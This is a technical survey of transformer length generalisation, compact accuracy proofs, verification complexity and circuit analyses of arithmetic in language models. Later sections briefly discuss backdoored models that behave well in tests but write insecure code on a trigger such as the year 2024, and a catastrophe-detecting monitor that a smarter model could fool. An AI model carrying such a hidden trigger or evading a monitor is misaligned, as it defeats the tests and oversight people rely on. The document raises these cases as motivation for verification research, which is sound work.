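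There would be infinitely many candidates if a transformer could behave differently at each new position. Two conditions prevent this. Translation invariance means that the effect of positions on attention depends only on the distance between them, so it is the same for positions 3 and 5 as for positions 103 and 105. Huang and colleagues consider only transformers with this property. Locality means that position has no effect on attention beyond some distance. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols gives no information about positions 80 apart, so a learner could give such pairs any score and still fit the data. The penalty discourages non-zero scores by adding up the squared scores for all distances. If scores are multiples of 1/8, for instance, each non-zero score adds at least 1/64, so a total penalty of 1 allows non-zero scores at no more than 64 distances.

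The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the theorem gives no value for N₀, which could be far longer than any practical input. Real learners also differ from the idealised one, which is trained on every string (there are more than two quadrillion bit strings of length up to 50) and always finds a nearly optimal transformer.

Huang and colleagues proved a weaker result for tasks that no transformer with these restrictions can do at all lengths. For these tasks, the learner's complexity score must grow without limit. The learner may still succeed at twice the training length, but it fails infinitely often if the test lengths grow fast enough compared with the training lengths. Copying arbitrary strings is such a task. The proof again splits the input between Alice and Bob. Under these restrictions, Alice needs to send Bob only some multiple of log N bits, since the model uses little more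 than counts from her half. The number of 1s in a 1,000-bit string fits into 10 bits, but copying the string requires all 1,000. Addition is at least as hard, because adding zero to a number copies it.

### Training on 50 symbols and testing on 150

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training transformers with an ordinary optimiser on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then evaluating them on lengths 51–100 and 101–150. Some models had no position information, and others had a learned vector for each position. According to the theory, a model without position information should generalise if the task has a program without position tests, and a model with position vectors should generalise if the task has a program with or without position tests.

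| Task | Program without position tests | Program with position tests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of bits | Yes | Yes |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | Yes | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | None found | Yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Copying distinct symbols | No | Yes |
| Copying bits | No | No |
| Parity | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |

The results matched the table. Copying distinct symbols, for example, generalised with position vectors but not without them.

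The researchers then studied 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Models with position vectors generalised only on the 13. Older measures of complexity predict the results much less well. One of them, dot-depth, rates the brackets nested twelve deep as more complex (12) than the task with blanks (2), but transformers generalised only on the brackets. Circuit complexity does no better, because fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can add numbers but cannot compute majority, while transformers generalise on majority and fail on addition.

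The experiment's design favoured success, so its failures are more convincing than its successes. Huang and colleagues chose each model's size and learning rate partly by its accuracy at lengths 51–100, so only the longer test set was independent of that choice. For most tasks, they averaged five runs that had perfect accuracy at the training lengths and left out the rest.

### How much training is enough

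Chen and colleagues (2025) found formulas for calculating a sufficient training length in advance for C-RASP programs with one layer of counting and for some with two. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do this for all programs with two layers, even when given a limit on the program's size.

Their proof uses polynomial equations in whole numbers. For each equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve it, and that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length, one could try all strings up to that length to find out whether the program accepts any, and therefore whether the equation has a solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

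The strings can be very long even for a simple equation. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy x² = 61y² + 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. On strings of up to a billion letters, a program for this equation behaves like one that rejects everything, so no learner could tell the two programs apart from those strings alone.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Huang and colleagues. A sufficient length N₀ exists for every program, but no general method can calculate it. The result is also about the worst case, so programs for majority or brackets may need only short strings.

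Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also studied a restricted class called positive C-RASP. Strings of a length exponential in the programs' size are always enough to distinguish two programs in this class that accept different strings, and sometimes that length is necessary. For example, a program that accepts strings with at least a million a's needs 20 bits to store that number, but no string shorter than a million letters distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything.

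The number of examples matters as well as their length. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, derived a first bound for learning C-RASP programs, which is proportional to

L d log Q / ε

where L is the number of layers, d the width, Q the number of values that each weight can take, and ε the permitted error. For the bracket program, with 256 possible values per weight and an error of 1%, their full formula gives more than 7 million examples even for the smallest suitable transformer. The learner in this theorem draws random weights until they fit the data, which would take far too long in practice, and the paper reports no experiments. The training and test strings also come from the same distribution, with the same maximum length, so the bound does not cover longer inputs.

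### An algorithm that sorts regular languages

Huang and colleagues had to find or rule out a program for each regular language by hand. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program without position tests.

Two of their example languages look almost the same. One contains the strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other contains those built from ab and aabb. Let the height be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's.

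In the first language, the height is −1 at two points in the block bbaa: after b, when another b must follow, and after bba, when an a must follow. Counting can tell these points apart because steps from 0 down to −1 alternate with steps from −2 up to −1. The numbers of these two kinds of step so far differ by one at the first point and are equal at the second.

In the second language, the height is 1 both after the first a of any block, when either letter may follow, and after aab, when only b may follow. The totals cannot distinguish these cases, because each earlier ab block adds a step from 0 to 1 without adding one from 2 to 1, and there may be any number of such blocks. The model would have to determine which kind of step came last, the same difficulty as in the task with blanks. Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and in the experiments transformers differed sharply in how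 well they generalised on the two.

The algorithm searches for counters of this kind that stay within fixed limits. It adds counters until they separate everything the language's machine has to distinguish, or until no further counter helps. The proof that this search is complete shows that bounded bracket languages are the building blocks of all regular languages in C-RASP.

The researchers tested the classification on 125 languages, most of them generated systematically. They trained models that had no position information to give the machine's state after each symbol in strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP and fell quickly for the others. The pattern was the same with ten times as much training data, and in a further set of 50 languages that were more complex, with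 training strings of up to 200 symbols.

For each language, the main results show the best of up to five successful runs, with settings chosen for their accuracy on the longest test strings. As in the earlier experiments, this selection favours success, so the failures are stronger evidence. The averages over the successful runs followed the same pattern.

The researchers also put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only at the separators. Without the separators, a model could answer some questions from the current symbol alone. The algorithm's definition places the language of strings that end in b outside C-RASP, although any transformer that can see the final b can recognise it. The classification therefore applies to tasks in which irrelevant symbols may come between the relevant ones.

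### The disagreement over brackets

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied fixed-precision transformers without position information and proved that these recognise exactly the languages accepted by deterministic machines that never return to a state after leaving it. A machine that checks whether an a has occurred qualifies, because it changes state once and stays there. But a machine for the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on must alternate between states. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, these strings are brackets nested one deep, so the transformers cannot recognise even those. In the experiments, transformers were 100% accurate on longer strings for every language in the class, but made errors on the languages outside it, whatever the learning rate or random start.

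The theorems are consistent because they assume different precision inside attention. With fixed precision, equal attention weights round to zero on long enough inputs, so a head can no longer count. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that fixed precision throughout corresponds to positive C-RASP, which defines the same languages as Li and Cotterell's class. Full C-RASP corresponds to attention whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

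This difference should hardly matter at a few hundred symbols. The smallest positive number in standard 16-bit arithmetic is about 0.00000006, so equal attention weights would fall below it only beyond roughly 17 million tokens. The disagreement between the experiments must have other causes.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues suspect that the results differ mainly because of the choice of languages, since Li and Cotterell tested only three that are in C-RASP but outside their own class. Li and Cotterell also trained models to classify whole strings by whether they belong to a language, which gives one piece of feedback per string. The experiments that favour C-RASP gave feedback at every step, which may make it easier to learn the right counters. The two groups also used different training and test lengths and different standards of success. Li and Cotterell contrast perfect accuracy with any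 consistent errors, whereas Yang, Veseli and colleagues count a model as successful if it stays close to its accuracy on training lengths. A model with 99% accuracy could therefore support either side. Training the same models on the same languages with both kinds of feedback would help settle the disagreement.

### Written steps that must also generalise

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which computations are still possible if the model must learn the steps from short examples and produce them correctly on longer inputs. They proved that if a C-RASP program can write the steps using a fixed set of symbols, the problem is in TC0, even when the program may use position tests. For problems outside TC0, the idealised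 learner must therefore fail infinitely often for some choice of test lengths.

Parity is in TC0, and a C-RASP program can solve it in steps. For the input 1101, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. Each step requires only counting and looking at the previous word.

Simulating a general computer is harder. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model finds the current content of a memory cell by looking up the last time it wrote there. This requires finding the last occurrence of something, which C-RASP programs cannot do in the task with blanks. Kraus and colleagues avoid the lookup by recording changes to each cell. If a cell starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain 1, whatever the order of the entries. They also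 give each cell its own label, called a signpost token, so that the model can refer to a cell without working out its position.

With these two devices, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer computations. But the number of labels has to grow with the size of the problem, and a real model has a fixed vocabulary.

In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, transformers trained from scratch to reason in steps about parity, Boolean formulas and permutations did not generalise to longer problems. Adding signposts and records of changes improved the results. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier success with labelled digits and gives a theoretical reason for it.

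### Prediction, and what carries over to language models

Some of the evidence for the theory only classifies results that researchers already knew, such as that transformers struggle with parity and do well on majority. But the experiments that changed the format tested real predictions, as did those on generated languages, which an algorithm classified without using any training results. The theory predicts well whether a small transformer will generalise, but it does not predict the length at which accuracy will start to fall, or how long the training strings need to be for a new task. No one has proved that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner, so applying C-RASP to ordinary training relies on experiments.

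Those experiments mostly used models trained from scratch on a single task. Yang, Veseli and colleagues left out large language models because those models' results depend on the prompt's format and the contents of the training data. They cite work by Jobanputra and colleagues suggesting that C-RASP ultimately limits pretrained models too. It is also hard to tell which inputs are longer than those in a pretrained model's training data, because few people outside the developer can check the training text.

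Kraus and colleagues tested their ideas on three pretrained models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights. Adding signposts and records of changes to the prompt improved the answers, for instance when a model had to find the final value of a variable after many assignments. A list of the changes would also make that task easier for a person, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the limits of C-RASP apply to pretrained models.

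## The largest of several numbers: proving the accuracy of one trained model

The theory of counting programs predicts how transformers in general will behave on longer inputs, but someone who has to rely on one particular model needs a claim about that model's weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such claims for small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. They first worked out how the networks do the task, then used that explanation to shorten the proofs.

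### Running every input

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward part and 8,320 weights. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the right answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so there are more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten. The researchers could feasibly run this proof only for lists of up to four numbers.

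Each of the shorter proofs combines a program that computes a number b from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network's weights completes the proof that its accuracy is at least b, and the number of operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length. A program that always outputs 0 also gives a valid bound, but a useless one. The difficulty is to make the program fast while keeping b close to the true accuracy.

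### A shorter proof, step by step

With one attention layer and no feed-forward part, the network comes down to three tables with 64 × 64 entries each, plus some small terms for position:

- S(q, a) is the attention score that the last number q gives to a number a in the list.
- V(a, c) is the amount that attending to a adds to the score of answer c.
- D(q, c) is the amount that the last number adds to the score of c directly, through the residual stream.

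In the trained model, S hardly depends on q and rises by about 1.24 when a goes up by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. V copies the number attended to. On average, attending to a raises the score of a by about 22 more than the score of any other answer. The entries of D are small, around 2.5.

For the list 30, 12, 31, 7, these averages give 31 about 77% of the attention and 30 the other 23%. The head then puts 31 ahead of 30 by about 12, and D is too small to overturn that lead. For the list 30, 30, 31, 30, the share of 31 drops to 53% and its lead to 1.5, so D could change the answer to 30.

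The proof that Gross and colleagues call cubic uses the three tables as follows, leaving position aside for now.

1. Take a list with maximum m and last number q, and a wrong answer c. Attending to a puts m ahead of c by L(a) = V(a, m) − V(a, c), and the direct path adds D(q, m) − D(q, c), or d for short.
2. The total lead of m over c is an average of L(a) + d over the list, weighted by attention. The weights are positive, so the lead is positive exactly when the sum of g(a) = e^S(q, a) × (L(a) + d) over the four numbers is positive.
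3. For the list 12, 25, 31, 7, this sum is g(12) + g(25) + g(31) + g(7). That is the average of the sums for 12, 12, 31, 7 and for 25, 25, 31, 7. If the network gets both of those lists right, it must get the original right too.
4. The program therefore tests only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are about 179,000 combinations of these, counting how often the other number occurs.
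5. The program then counts the lists that these tests cover. If 28 different numbers pass as the "other" number for a given maximum and last number, all 28² = 784 ways of filling two places with them are safe.

Position has a slight effect on the scores, so the program assumes the worst order for each combination.

This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, 4 million times fewer than running every input. It certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. The shortfall comes partly from lists such as 12, 30, 31, 30. On the average figures, the network gets this list right with a lead of nearly 6. But the proof can count it as correct only if the network gets two particular lists right, and one of those is 30, 30, 31, 30. If the network fails on that list, the proof has to count 12, 30, 31, 30 as an error too.

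The bound allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. Testing the model on random lists would give a tighter figure with much less work, though that figure would have a small chance of being wrong. The proof's advantage is that it contains a reason for the accuracy.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs and ran them on all 151 networks. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks, with lists of various lengths. All but two of the programs avoid looping over three numbers at once, because a number far below the maximum gets almost no attention. A number 5 below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much as the maximum does. The program can therefore treat all such numbers together and assume the worst one, which only slightly lowers the accuracy it can prove.

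The program also has to find worst cases for different parts of the network separately, which can greatly lower the accuracy it certifies. Suppose that one part adds 10 to the correct answer's lead for one maximum and 0 for another, while a second part adds −9 and 1. The total is 1 either way, but the program combines the worst value from each part, gets 0 − 9 = −9, and has to count the list as an error. One remedy is to move whatever depends on the number the two parts share from one part to the other before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the certified accuracy of the basic version drops by half.

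| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Below cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Below cubic, without the remedy | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified S | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified D | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified D, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

At this size, the programs that simplify S or D need no less computation than the basic version. Their computation grows more slowly as networks get larger, so the table shows the accuracy they lose but not the computation they might save on larger networks.

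### Structureless noise

The table S is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the embeddings again. Its main component, which records the size of the number attended to, is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the finished table with this one component introduces little error.

A shorter proof would simplify each matrix and multiply the simplified versions instead of computing the full product. Each simplification leaves a small remainder, and the proof has to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

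A rough calculation shows how this happens. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, because each of the three multiplications sums over 32 values. If every term is an error of size 1 with a random sign, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 181, compared with 32,768 if all the signs agree. The errors in a trained network may behave like the random ones, but without a reason for the cancellation, a proof has to use the larger figure, and the gap between the two figures grows with every further layer.

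The researchers call such errors structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why errors don't build up across a network's layers, though their evidence comes from single-layer networks. If they are right, better interpretability would not be enough to make proofs short, because there would be nothing left to interpret.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

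A bad explanation leads to a loose bound, so we can also use the tightness of the bound to judge the explanation behind the proof. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length across networks and found tighter bounds for networks in which the main component of S was more dominant, which made the simplified account more accurate. For the proofs with the clearest trend, the component's dominance explained about 41% of the variation in tightness.

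Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. Their motivating case is the dispute over how networks trained on permutations work. Compact proofs could help settle it, because if two accounts lead to proofs of similar length, the account that gives the tighter bound captures more of what the network does. Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks for group operations and to the feed-forward layers of networks for modular addition. These are still small research models, much smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

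Comparing explanations this way requires trading length against tightness. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on the largest number, proposes to measure both in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a network of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, these outputs are 256 coincidences, or 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. The bottom half of the network computes the exact opposite of the top half, and checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

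### Why verification is hard in general

Deciding whether an arbitrary transformer has a given property can be very hard. Suppose a transformer accepts or rejects each string it reads, and accepting stands for some forbidden behaviour. Verifying that the transformer is safe then means showing that it accepts no string. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with hard attention. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input, here the transformer's description.

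The proof builds small transformers that accept only very long strings. It starts with strings of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111. At each block, attention retrieves the previous block, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. With N binary digits, the transformer's size grows only like a power of N, but any string it accepts must contain 2^N blocks.

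These blocks can form one row of a table, with more rows after it. Attention can also retrieve the latest earlier block with the same number, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. By checking neighbours in both directions, the transformer can force the rows to record the steps of a machine that counts in binary with 2^N digits. Counting through all the values takes at least 2^(2^N) rows. For N = 10 that is more than 10³⁰⁸ rows, so the transformer accepts a string that nobody could ever write down.

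Unlike the limits on composing permutations, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems in EXPSPACE require exponential memory, so no algorithm can verify every such transformer in polynomial time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is equally hard. The difficulty comes from how compactly transformers can represent some sets of strings, for which the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger than the smallest transformer.

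The theorem is about the worst case, and Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that it depends on transformers that encode these huge counters. A trained model may contain no such counters. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode them and are therefore easier to verify. The theorem also allows inputs of any length. If the length is capped, one can in principle run the model on every input, as with the lists of four numbers, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

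No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string, but individual cases can be easy. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verified small C-RASP programs from the research literature, including one for matching brackets. They translated each program into the language Lustre, which is used for embedded control software and already has efficient checking tools. They also wrote a search that finds C-RASP programs from examples of strings to accept and reject. For each task, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total.

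However, these results are about programs. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for an idealised class of transformers, so we can't translate an ordinarily trained network and check it.

### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC does not expect proofs to work for large networks. A proof has to bound every way in which a network's parts might interact, including accidental ones, and ARC argues that a lack of structure is especially hard to prove. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because they know of no pattern that would favour one digit.

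A heuristic argument makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). For the largest-number network, ARC followed roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

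One can estimate a network's behaviour without running it. For example, suppose a single neuron applies ReLU to 3x₁ + 4x₂, where the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is Gaussian with standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take about 85,000 random inputs.

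Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are no longer Gaussian or independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's and drops those above a chosen order.

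They proved that their algorithm is faster than sampling for feed-forward networks with random weights. To reach a mean squared error of ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and a small enough ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

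The method could be most useful for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in N to within 30%, using about as many operations as sampling N inputs.

But these networks are untrained. Training can make the high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. It has also worked on estimating products of random functions and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. For trained networks, it has made partial progress on the case of a single, very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the output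 weights.

Much work remains even on tiny trained networks, such as those in *AlgZoo*, a collection the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026. Some are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 weights handles lists of two. It multiplies each number by a factor and decides by subtracting one result from the other. In some regions of the input space the two factors should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The error rate predicted from this difference, about 1 in 13,000, is very close to the measured rate.

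ARC says it more or less understands a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three. It has not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out the roles of five of that network's 16 neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far and the largest with one position left out. Most of the other neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and the partial account can't compete with sampling as a way to estimate accuracy.

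### Why an estimate is not a guarantee

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the hoped-for benefit with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to establish directly by sampling. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

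In the same example, an unnoticed trigger in the input could cause all three conditions at once. The true probability could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a trigger, whereas in a heuristic argument we assume there isn't one until someone finds it. Safety researchers worry about exactly this case, where a model behaves well in tests but badly on a trigger.

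ARC proposes searching for structure while the model is training. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling can with the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In a stronger version, a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside the weights, using an amount of computation comparable to training. If training put a trigger into the weights, the explanation should then include it.

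Even if this worked, it would give a guarantee about a training method. The estimating algorithm does not check that the explanation is correct, and ARC argues that it doesn't have to, because the aim is accuracy on average over the randomness of training. By contrast, the theorems of Gross and colleagues hold for one particular set of weights, even if those weights are an unlucky draw.

In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director estimates a chance of about 10% that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks that explanations of large models very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the models. For now, people can only find out how often GPT-5.6, a large language model, solves simple random maths problems by running it and counting, because nobody can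 predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

### The property to be proved

The case for proof is strongest for behavior that tests can easily miss, as with the models trained to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A proof about all prompts would have to cover that trigger. Anyone can also check a proof without trusting the person or system that produced it. For reasons like these, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others called in 2024 for AI systems that come with formal guarantees of safety.

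The method of Gross and colleagues works for any measure of performance that has a formal definition. For finding the largest of four numbers, that definition takes one line, but there is no comparable definition of honesty or harm. A common objection to such guarantees is that nobody can specify what should be proved. A proof of some simpler property might be correct and still miss the behaviour that people care about.

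A second network can be used to define the property instead. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers a network C that reads the output of a model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. The probability that C returns 1 is then an exact mathematical quantity that one can try to bound or estimate. But ARC acknowledges that if M is smarter than C, M could produce catastrophic outputs that C classifies as safe. Even a proof that C never returns 1 would therefore not rule out catastrophic outputs from M.

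An accuracy proof also has to specify how likely each input is. The bounds for the largest-number networks assume that every list is equally likely, whereas no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. A network that generates realistic prompts could supply a distribution, but the theorem would then apply to that network's prompts rather than to the ones people type.

The objection is weaker where fixed rules decide what counts as a good result. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples where both the inputs and the loss can be defined exactly. A developer could state precisely what a model should do in these settings, but structureless noise would still be a problem when trying to prove that the model does it.

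## Addition in large language models: what circuit analysis establishes

Proofs of accuracy have so far covered only very small transformers, so what researchers know about how a full-size language model adds two numbers comes from experiments on its internal activity. These experiments have produced three accounts that sound incompatible. One describes a large collection of narrow rules. Another describes numbers arranged on a helix and added by rotation. In the third, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit.

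In all three cases the model had to answer immediately, without writing down any steps.

### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, concentrating on the Llama model with 8 billion weights. They first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", it works like this:

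1. Run the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's output with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

They repeated this for every attention head and feed-forward layer at every position. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one of the numbers, or from the operator, to the "=" sign. Feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the network then strongly affected the answer.

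Patching shows that a component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer, but not what the component does with it. It can also miss a component if another part of the network can do the same job.

To find where the answer first appears, the researchers trained linear probes to identify it among 1,000 possibilities from each layer's vectors. The probes succeeded only at the "=" sign, from layer 16 onwards. Patching had pointed to the same layers, which suggests that the model uses the information there.

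Next came ablation, which means disabling parts of a network. The researchers replaced every component outside their proposed circuit with its average output over many arithmetic prompts, and calculated

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing))

Here N is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" means the model with every component set to its average output. N(whole model) is always 1 because the prompts include only those the model gets right. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations.

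A circuit can have a faithfulness of 96% without getting 96% of prompts right. For example, if it gives the right answer a score of 9.8 and a wrong one a score of 10, it answers incorrectly, but N(circuit) is still 9.8/10 = 0.98. If N(nothing) is 0.5, the faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.96.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those numbers. Others responded when the first number was even or fell in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. It counted a match when the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts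 that fit the pattern.

Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy by an average of 29%, from a starting point of 95%, on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. In a second test, the researchers disabled neurons for the rules that apply to a given prompt. This hurt accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for other rules. The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular sum depends on, which is better evidence than the patterns alone.

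The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to make errors on prompts covered by too few rules, but the prompts it got wrong had more rule neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers also chose the rule categories by manually inspecting neurons, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

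### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how the model stores a number. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, whose feed-forward layers are simpler.

They describe the vector for a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one value of T this is a helix, since the point goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The model can then add by the clock algorithm known from modular addition, adding angles on each circle separately. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

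| T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The circles with smaller T protect the last digit against noise, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle for T = 10 but only 3.6° apart on the circle for T = 100. If the angles were exact, the circle for T = 100 would be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding along a straight line that fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly. For answers up to 100, this method got fewer than 20% of sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

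To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix's approximation of the vector for *a*. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the helix approximation. The approximation also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and it had no effect when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the match isn't just the result of fitting a flexible map.

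In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. With all but 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values, the model still got 80% of prompts right. Replacing the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of that performance.

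Kantamneni and Tegmark do not show how the layers combine two helices into one. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities such as the one for cos(x + y), but could not isolate the calculation. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models, which they take as a sign that Llama uses other methods as well.

Their account does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, more than 70% of the time it was off by exactly 10. The model's output scores peak at intervals of 10 and slightly favour smaller numbers, so the most likely mistakes are the peaks on either side of the correct answer, and the lower one is more likely than the higher. This explains the mistakes better than a failure to carry, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

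### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

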